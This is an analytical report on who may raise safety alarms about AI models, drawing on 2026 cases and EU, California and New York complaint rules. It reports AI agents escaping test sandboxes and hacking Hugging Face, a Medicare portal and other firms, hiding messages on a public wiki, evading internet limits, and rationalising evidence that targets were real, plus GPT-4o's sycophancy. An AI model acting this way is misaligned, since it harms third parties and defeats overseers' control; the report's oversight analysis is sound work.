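# Who should have standing to raise safety alarms about deployed AI models

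## What a safety alarm is and what it means to have standing

A safety alarm is a report, sent to someone who can act on it, that an AI model in public use has caused or could cause harm. The senders include users, parents, researchers, employees, campaign groups and companies that build products on another company's model. The recipients are mostly AI developers, government agencies and independent databases. Each recipient has rules about whose reports it will accept, and anyone whose reports it accepts has standing. These rules matter because a recipient that accepts reports from everyone may get more than it has time to check, but limiting reports to a chosen group will miss any problems that group does not see.

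In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In October the US nonprofit Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers had talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and the linked parent accounts received no alerts. Fowler (2026), a member of the testing team, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations lasted an hour. Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

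OpenAI disputed the finding, saying that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, then ran a test in which it waited at least a day after linking four pairs of accounts. Once the simulated teenagers began asking about suicide and self-harm, two of the four parents received alerts in under 15 minutes and the other two received none (Brinsa, 2026, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*). Slow linking is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but four pairs are far too few to estimate how often alerts fail. Human reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent, so a missing alert may reflect their decision rather than a malfunction, and outsiders cannot see which conversations reached them.

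A parent could hardly have reported this because, as Brinsa points out, an alert that never comes looks the same to them as a day on which nothing happened. A teenager might not know that an alert was due, or might be glad that none came. OpenAI's reviewers know about the conversations they receive, but not necessarily the others. That leaves the testers, who had suffered no harm because the 13-year-olds in their tests were fictional. They could have reported the problem to OpenAI, a state attorney general or a public database. Both groups of testers published their findings, which gave them no right to anything from OpenAI, though the company did respond in the press. Publication can still have other effects. The Center says its earlier research is helping Oregon in a child safety lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT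 Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

### Flaw, hazard, near miss, incident

People use these words loosely, and recipients use them to reject reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw need not have caused harm. Silence on new parent-linked accounts is a flaw in this sense if OpenAI led parents to expect otherwise. But people can disagree about what counts as an implicit policy. For example, parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor teenagers instead of giving them answers, but teenagers can easily exit this mode. Common Sense Media counted this as a failed control, while OpenAI told Fried that the exit was intentional.

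A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security specialists use "vulnerability" to mean much the same thing. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for medical questions, offers an example. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the tool 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In more than half of the emergencies, the tool advised less urgent care than physicians had judged necessary. By OpenAI's count, about 40 million people were using it each day. Weak advice on emergencies is a hazard when that many people might follow it, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed.

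A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one of the Mount Sinai asthma cases, the tool's explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. Suppose a real patient received that advice and her brother drove her to hospital anyway. That would be a near miss, and no one else would know about it unless one of them reported it.

An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's published rules discourage such behaviour, so this was an incident even if nobody can name a person it injured. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used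 ChatGPT each week. The damage to any one of them could be too slight to complain about because it was spread over so many. This is called non-victim harm, which means a harm or hazard with no identifiable injured person because it is thinly spread, has not happened yet, or escapes the notice of those it affects.

Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim (2025) count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A narrower definition that excludes them is more useful for questions of standing, because near misses often leave nobody with a reason to complain.

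### Standing in court

The term "standing" comes from law. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show standing before a judge will consider whether the defendant broke the law. The usual authority for the test is the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact" that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The injury must be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it.

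The facts show how strict this is. US law requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife authorities before funding projects that might threaten endangered species. In 1986 the government limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas, and a conservation group sued. Two of its members swore that they had travelled abroad to study endangered animals and intended to go back. The Court held that an intention to return some day, without definite plans, does not establish an imminent injury. The group also relied on a clause in the statute that let any citizen sue. The majority rejected this argument too, holding that Congress cannot turn a grievance everyone shares into a personal right to sue. Many scholars had believed that a statute could do this, according to commentary that the legal publisher Justia prints with the opinion. Three of the nine justices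 would not have turned the group away for lack of standing.

On this test, the family of a teenager who came to harm after a missed alert might have standing. A parent whose child is fine would struggle to show it, and so would a campaign group that objects on behalf of parents in general. A large membership would not help the group much, since in 2009 the Court rejected an organisation's argument that some of its many members would surely visit the land at issue. Testers can sometimes sue. In 1982 the Court held that people who pose as home-seekers to expose discrimination may sue in their own right. But that ruling depended on a housing law that gave everyone a right to truthful information about available homes, and a tester of chatbots would need to find a comparable right.

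Standing to report should be easier to get than standing to sue, and it gives the holder less. A court judgment binds the defendant, so it is reasonable to ask who is entitled to seek one, but a report by itself compels nobody. The constitutional rule behind *Lujan* also governs only federal courts, not company inboxes or agency hotlines. The majority held that vindicating the public interest is the job of Congress and the President, without calling the public's interest in wildlife unimportant. Someone with a general worry about an AI model therefore has good reason to take it to a regulator, and if the regulator borrowed the courts' injury test, that person would have nowhere to take it.

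### Three levels of standing to report

"Standing to report" can mean quite different things, depending on what the recipient owes in return.

| Level | What the recipient must do | What the reporter can do if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Right to have a report received | Accept the report and keep a record of it | Nothing within the channel |
| Right to an answer | Tell the reporter what it did about the report, and why | Hold the recipient to a reply, and dispute its reasons |
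| Right to force a decision | Act, or formally refuse and give grounds | Take the refusal to someone with power to overturn it |

The work required per report rises steeply from one row to the next. Software can record a report, but an honest answer requires a person who has looked into it, and a decision open to challenge requires something close to an investigation. An argument for giving everyone the lowest level of standing therefore doesn't justify giving everyone the highest, and objections to the highest level don't justify refusing to accept reports.

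The GPT-4o update shows how much can depend on the level of standing. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose job was to notice such things, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against trials in which a small number of users had seemed to like the new version, and went ahead. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users were complaining in large numbers within days, and the company withdrew the update. OpenAI has since said that launching it was the wrong call and promised to block releases on the basis of such qualitative warnings. That promise gives the testers' reports more weight, but the company still makes the decision.

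### Three grounds for claiming it

People who want standing usually claim it because they have been harmed, because they know something, or because they speak for the public.

Courts prefer to base standing on harm, for good reason. An injured person knows first-hand what happened and has a stake in seeing it put right, and requiring harm keeps out people who merely disapprove. But under this requirement, nobody can raise an alarm until damage has occurred, and the victim must then notice the damage and connect it with the AI system. The GPT-4o trials suggest that victims may not do so, since the people exposed to the model's flattery approved of it.

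The argument for basing standing on knowledge is that a warning is more useful the more its sender knows, whether or not the sender has been hurt, and that relevant knowledge is spread among many people. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped. They also cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the total and added information to another 7 percent. These gains are modest, but worth having where an extra report takes little effort to read. However, somebody has to decide who is knowledgeable, and if the recipient is the company whose product is at fault, it can define expertise in a way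 that excludes its critics. Insiders often know the most, but they may also have the most to lose by speaking.

Speaking for the public is the only ground for standing available for some non-victim harms. Two advocacy groups, rather than an injured teenager or an OpenAI employee, revealed that alerts were missing, and they had to go looking to find this out. But nobody elected these groups, and a recipient cannot easily check whether a group speaks for parents or for its donors. The ground also has no natural limit, since anyone can claim to act for everyone. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Lujan*, but that worry has much less force when someone wants a report received than when they want to force a decision.

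### Five kinds of channel, four tests

A regulator complaint goes to a public body with some power over the company. The EU, California and New York have different rules on who may file and what the body must then do. A whistleblower tool takes reports from employees and other insiders, normally with a promise to protect their identity. The law may also protect them from retaliation.

A researcher safe harbor is a promise or rule that people who test a system in good faith and report what they find will not be sued, prosecuted or banned for it. Without one, the person best able to demonstrate a flaw may have to break the terms of service to do so. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run one, mostly for security vulnerabilities, and each company decides which reports are valid.

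A registry collects reports about many companies' systems so that people can find patterns in them. The AI Incident Database, for instance, invites submissions from the public. A registry can publish what it receives but cannot make a developer fix anything.

Some of these channels accept reports from anyone, and others only from a defined group. Finding the right one is a problem. Longpre and colleagues surveyed a dozen reporting systems and met many AI researchers who did not know that such options existed. No single kind of channel is likely to be enough, either. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in US health care had left incidents unrecorded and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining voluntary reports with reports from the public and a legal duty on companies to report. That legal duty would not help an outsider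 get a hearing.

Four tests help in judging a channel. The first is noise, meaning how many of the reports are wrong, trivial or impossible to check. The usual measure is the confirmation rate, the share of reports that the recipient finds to be real, but it can be hard to decide whether a report is real even when it comes from physicians writing in a leading journal. The Mount Sinai figure for missed emergencies, 51.6 percent, rests on four of the 60 cases, in 16 variations each. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of those four cases to six other AI models. The models under-triaged 17 percent of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50 percent of the time in free text. All the under-triaged free-text answers recommended same-day care, which the scoring scale treats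 as less than an emergency. The re-test did not include ChatGPT Health itself, so it does not refute the original alarm, but it makes the size of the problem very uncertain. A recipient who can mark a report only true or false has no good way to record that uncertainty.

Abuse means using a channel to do damage, for example by flooding it so that genuine reports get missed, or by filing false accusations against a person. Strategic filing means reporting mainly for a purpose other than safety, such as gaining an edge over a competitor or in a lawsuit, and the report may still be accurate. A filer's motives are usually hard to judge from outside. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it assesses, and states that it keeps full editorial independence. A reader could suspect its motives because of that funding, but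 the funding has no bearing on whether the alerts arrived.

The fourth test, coverage of non-victim harms, conflicts with the other three. Letting fewer people report is the obvious way to reduce noise, abuse and strategic filing, but every restriction risks excluding the only people who were looking for a problem. A channel reserved for injured users might do well on the first three tests, but the testers could not have used it to report the missing alerts.

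## Working out who is placed to notice each kind of danger

Before deciding who may file reports, the designer of a reporting channel should list the dangers it has to catch and work out who could notice each one. Starting with a list of reporters is risky. For ChatGPT's teen alerts, most designers would probably have put parents at the top of that list, but parents were among the people least able to notice a missing alert.

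The table below shows which of eight groups of observers are well placed to notice each of six dangers. "Yes" means that the group is well placed to notice the danger itself. "Partly" means that its members may see signs of the danger but often can't tell their cause or the extent of the problem. "No" means that they would normally have to hear of it from others. Downstream providers are companies that build their own AI products on another company's model. The entries are judgements, and anyone designing a reporting channel for a particular product will probably need to change a few.

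| Danger | Injured users | Other users | Downstream providers | Outside researchers | Employees | Breached companies | Government testers | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a user | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Injury to a third party | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Thinly spread bias or persuasion | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
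| Dangerous capability not yet misused | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent acting outside its task | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Weak safeguards inside the company | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

No group is clearly placed to notice injury to a third party. The injured person may never have used the system, and so may belong to none of the groups considered here. In October 2025 the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, disclosed that up to 3,000 applicants to a housing programme might have had their data exposed through ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database. The applicants had no way of seeing this. Even if they had found out, those without a ChatGPT account could not have used a reporting form that required an account name.

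Testing for a dangerous capability often means switching off a model's safeguards, which company staff and government testers can arrange but most outside researchers can't. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model was running without its cybersecurity safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

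Weak safeguards inside a company are visible mainly to the people who work there. At Meta, an AI agent that staff used internally gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, and for almost two hours employees had unauthorised access to company and user data, as Bonifield reported for The Verge. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. An outsider could not have known about the incident or checked that statement. Employees have more "yes" entries than anyone else, but a designer should hesitate to rely on them alone, because they can lose their jobs for reporting.

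### How the 2026 breaches came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or browsing the web. These breaches are a useful test of the table because the dates are mostly known.

The first to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for material that might help them with the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according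 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems on 19 July, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response and had found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had records of the tests, but they had to share what they knew to see that they were investigating the same incident.

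OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look through its own tests. The company began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were attempting hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, noticed a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else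 as serious.

Irregular says it told the other affected developers in late July, and that the same issue caused the breaches at Google, Meta and Anthropic, along with some at OpenAI separate from the Hugging Face attack. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) traces how the news then came out in stages. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection before Anthropic's review, so Google and Meta probably learned of their own breaches because of that review. Meta confirmed its case, the subject of The Information's exclusive *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, on 5 August. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google decided that this did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Fischer and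 Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) points out that Google confirmed the breaches in September only because the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

In the Australian case, the victim heard about the breach almost three months after it happened. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. Although OpenAI knew more about the breach than anyone else, it reported it on 10 September by emailing Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later, during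 a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises these details from documents tabled in parliament.

| Breach | First to notice | From breach to developer's knowledge | From developer's knowledge to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
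| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | About 6 weeks |
| First three Claude cases | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Fourth Claude case | Anthropic | About 7 months | Weeks |
| Meta | Irregular, probably through Anthropic | About 2 months, on Constantin's dates | About a week |
| Google | Irregular, probably through Anthropic | About 2 months | About 7 weeks |

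Hugging Face was the only breached organisation known to have raised the alarm itself, which supports the "partly" in its column. Developers had the records that would have revealed the other breaches, but mostly did not search them until somebody else's announcement prompted them to. Hugging Face's report helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review and probably to Irregular's warnings.

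According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Journalists belong on that list too. Besides the Google and Meta stories, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had been using public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and its officials had reportedly known for weeks (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). Reporters did not need to detect any of this themselves. With a source or a public trace to follow, they could ask a question that the company had to answer or visibly avoid.

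None of these breaches involved a deployed model in the form that customers use. The main attacker at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the version in the test had reduced safeguards. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards, and the Claude, Meta and Google models were undergoing security tests. Anthropic later found that one set of filters on its public products would have blocked all three of its main cases, and another would have blocked two.

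The breaches are therefore a poor test of the columns for users and downstream providers, who could not see these runs. Deployed models give better evidence about users, who complained about the flattering GPT-4o update within days. A channel for deployed models should still accept reports about models under test, because reporters may be unable to tell the difference. When Hugging Face published its account, it couldn't have known whether the intruder was a product or an experiment. A channel that required reporters to establish this first would have excluded Hugging Face's account, which was the most useful report of the year.

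### What a victims-only rule would miss

A channel that accepts reports only from people or organisations that an AI system has harmed would fail for harms that are spread out, latent or unnoticed, for a different reason in each case. The rule is simple, though, and Hugging Face would have been eligible to report under it.

When a harm is spread across many people, each person loses too little to complain about or even notice. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. It found tens of thousands of requests apparently made by AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. Most of the agents seem to have wanted ordinary statistics. When normal methods failed at three data providers, including the Australian Institute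 of Health and Welfare, agents tried hacking. They sent only a few probes to each, and the researchers saw no sign that any had worked. Someone running one of those sites would have had a few odd requests in the logs and no loss to report, so only people who could look across many sites could see the pattern.

Bias can be hard to see for the same reason. Suppose an AI tool for screening job applications passes 50 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 equally qualified women. Five women in each hundred miss an interview because of this gap, but none of the 55 who are rejected can tell whether she is one of the five. A researcher whom the tool has never harmed could find the gap by submitting a few thousand matched applications.

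When a harm is still latent, there is no victim to report it. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared server and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

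An employee who disagreed with the advice of 27 June could not have used a channel open only to victims, because the employee had not been injured. A report might not have changed anything, since the staff who handled the alert already knew about the scan. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and it accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. A report that reached those leaders might have helped. A victim could have used the channel two weeks later, but by then it was too late to prevent the breach.

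Victims can't report a harm they haven't noticed. In the most damaging of the Claude cases, the model got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows of real data. When Anthropic published its first account, it had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Both would have had standing under a victims-only rule, but no reason to use it. The developer was best able to report the harm, but it had also caused it and had the most to lose from publicity. Anthropic did come forward, but Google's decision shows that a company in that position may tell the public nothing until a journalist contacts it.

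Some of these gaps would close if the rule also let people file on a victim's behalf. This would help with unnoticed harms if somebody could identify the victim, but it wouldn't help with latent harms. In the case of a biased hiring tool, the reporter would have to name one of five women whom nobody can identify.

### Do people without a stake make worse reporters?

There is a reasonable case for preferring people with a stake. Someone an AI system has hurt knows first-hand what happened and often has the records to prove it. A stranger may have only partial information and loses little by being wrong, while the recipient has to spend time on the report either way.

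The investigations of OpenAI's agents give this argument some support. A team from the security firm Asymmetric Security investigated for 48 hours using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski et al., 2026) reports that agents got into staging environments (test copies of websites or software) and probed sites including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and the Mayo Clinic. But some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had seen sensitive data. Cable and colleagues described three hacking attempts, but not an agent's successful hack of the Medicare portal.

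Outsiders can also misread what they see. Constantin argues that people mistook the breaches at four developers for separate failures to control four models, when the main cause was one badly configured test environment at one supplier. A regulator who received a report about each breach might have opened four investigations and missed the supplier.

I would not press this point too far, because the supplier explanation is incomplete as well.

 

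Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. People who had worried about the models as well as the test environment were partly right.

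This example also suggests that having a stake does not make someone's reports accurate. Anthropic had the full transcripts and strong reason to get its account right, but it still had to correct a central claim. OpenAI's on-call staff could see far more than any outsider when they let the test continue. Cable and colleagues had not been harmed, yet they separated their stronger evidence from their weaker evidence, described the hacking attempts as minor and released their data for others to check. Lack of access to records limited them, and being victims would not have given them OpenAI's logs.

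But these were professional researchers, and their work became known partly because it was good. A member of the public may send something much less useful after one strange conversation with a chatbot. Careless reports rarely make the news, so the 2026 cases can't show how many an open channel would receive. They do suggest that requiring reporters to have been injured is a poor way to screen out careless reports. A recipient would learn more by asking what the reporter saw, how someone else could check it, and how sure the reporter is about the cause.

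## Who may complain to a regulator

Regulators in the EU, California and New York each run, or are about to run, at least one channel that anyone can use to complain, including researchers and campaign groups, without showing that they have been injured. But a complaint must concern a certain kind of AI system, a certain part of the law or a certain level of harm, and much of what outsiders notice doesn't fit.

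### Article 85: complaints from anyone

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI products sold or used in the EU. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" (any human being or organisation) complain if they have grounds to think that someone has broken those rules. The complaint goes to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products comply with the law. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the July 2026 text, which requires the authority to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not oblige the authority to investigate a particular complaint or to tell the complainant what it decided. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the public much the same description of the right to complain.

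Complaints about products like ChatGPT go instead to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, rewriting Article 75, which sets out who supervises which systems, but leaving Articles 85, 89 and 90 unchanged. The Office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. (A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it.) The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and Google Search among these. National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise go to the Office, including those in critical infrastructure and the courts.

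This division requires complainants to know who trained the model. A parent in Lyon who wants to complain about a homework app may not be able to tell from the app whether the company behind it trained its own general-purpose model or licensed someone else's. The complaint belongs with the AI Office if the company trained the model, and with a French authority if it licensed it.

The European Commission's AI Office takes complaints through an online form. It asks for the country where the incident occurred, a detailed description of the suspected breach, and the complainant's identity and contact details. Complainants can write in any official EU language. They receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. If they consent, the Office may pass the complaint to a national authority. This should help people who were wrong about which body supervises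 a product.

After receiving a complaint from a member of the public, the AI Office may use its powers but doesn't have to. Under the amended Act, if a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach and asks the Office to look into it, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, or give its reasons for not acting. If it does act, it must keep the authority informed. A member of the public has only a right to have a complaint received, so someone who wants reasons might do better to persuade a national authority to make the request, though the Office would send its reply to the authority.

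Complainants must also allege a breach of the AI Act, which is harder than describing a danger. The July amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027 at the earliest. A woman with evidence today that a screening tool disadvantages female applicants may have a case under discrimination law, but she would struggle to name a duty in the Act that the tool's maker already has to meet.

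### Article 89(2): complaints from companies that build on a model

The general form cannot be used for complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models. These companies must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If any part of the Act covers a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused, it is probably these articles.

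Only a downstream provider may file a formal complaint about these duties, and it can't do so anonymously. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, the company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, sign a form and email it with enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. Under Article 89, which Holistic AI's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* reproduces, the complaint must also give a contact point for the model's provider, the relevant provisions and the reasons for thinking that the provider broke them.

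Downstream providers can use this selective channel to complain about a different subject from the one the general form covers, but they have no stronger right to an answer. Users of either channel receive a reference number and a notice if their complaint is ineligible.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, says downstream providers are uniquely placed to help enforce these rules because they have technical documentation and know the model better than an average person. That is a fair reason to let them complain, but a weak reason to exclude everyone else. A specialist researcher may know far more about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen than a company that uses it to summarise insurance claims. The company also has a reason to keep quiet, because the supplier it accuses can get access to the complaint file, according to PPC Land.

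The Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. The definition sets no minimum size, so a campaign group that launched a small chatbot on someone else's model might qualify. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept a complaint from such a group. If it did, the restriction to downstream providers would be easy to get around.

### Article 90: alerts from the scientific panel

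The Act also gives a special role to a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons (European Commission, *Article 90*).

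Panel members may not work for an AI provider. Any member can start preparing an alert, but sending one requires a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) explains this voting rule by the consequences an alert could have for a company. The panel gets a faster and firmer response than anyone else. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that the AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. The Office must decide whether to take measures, such as demanding information or evaluating the model, and close the alert if it decides against them.

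Members of the public can't file an alert, but they may be able to influence one. The panel can hold a hearing with outside groups if at least three members ask for one, and it must publish the conclusions. Its members' names are public, so a researcher with a worrying result could write to one of them. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel can therefore take up non-victim harms without waiting for a complaint, though whether it takes up a particular one depends on its 31 members agreeing that it matters.

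### What remains for a member of the public

Suppose a retired engineer reads a developer's safety documents and concludes that the company never properly assessed a systemic risk. Her complaint concerns Article 55, which the general complaint form excludes. She can't use the channel for downstream providers because she has no AI product, and she isn't on the scientific panel.

The Future of Life Institute suggests a possible workaround. Article 85 refers to breaches of the Act in general, with no exception for model makers' duties. The "relevant" authority could mean the one in the complainant's own country, whatever the complaint is about. That authority would have to take the complaint into account, and Article 88 lets it ask the Commission to use its powers over model makers. The engineer could therefore reach the AI Office through the national authority.

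The Institute says this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice, and there are reasons to doubt it. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model makers, so a national authority could reply that it isn't the relevant authority. Even if it accepted the complaint, it could ask the Commission to act only where necessary and proportionate to help with its own tasks, and it wouldn't have to ask. A campaign group might reasonably try this route but would be unwise to depend on it.

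The engineer could also write to the AI Office informally. DATUREX's *Recital 162* makes clear that the Office can investigate model makers on its own initiative, so a letter or a published study might prompt it to act. But she would have no guarantee of receiving even a reference number.

One argument for excluding the public is that most of the duties concern documents outsiders never see, so the AI Office would have to read a lot of guesswork. That argument is much weaker for the summary of training data, which companies have to publish. An author who looks for that summary and finds none can prove the breach with a link, but only companies that build on the model can report it through the formal channel. The public also can't use either form to complain that a company concealed a serious incident, because the duty to report those incidents is in Article 55.

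### California and New York: anyone may report, but only a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws concern frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

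The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out New York's definition, which has the same four parts as California's. A critical safety incident is one of these:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
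- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic" risk here is a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

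California and New York require a report to contain the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Neither list includes the reporter's name. Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the California wording, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, has the New York list.

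An outsider may be unable to complete even this short list, because the form was designed for developers, who can look up the answers. When Hugging Face published its account of the July 2026 breach, it could have supplied the date and a very good description, but it could not have answered the question about internal use. It would also have had to explain why the breach met a legal definition that depends partly on information held by the developer.

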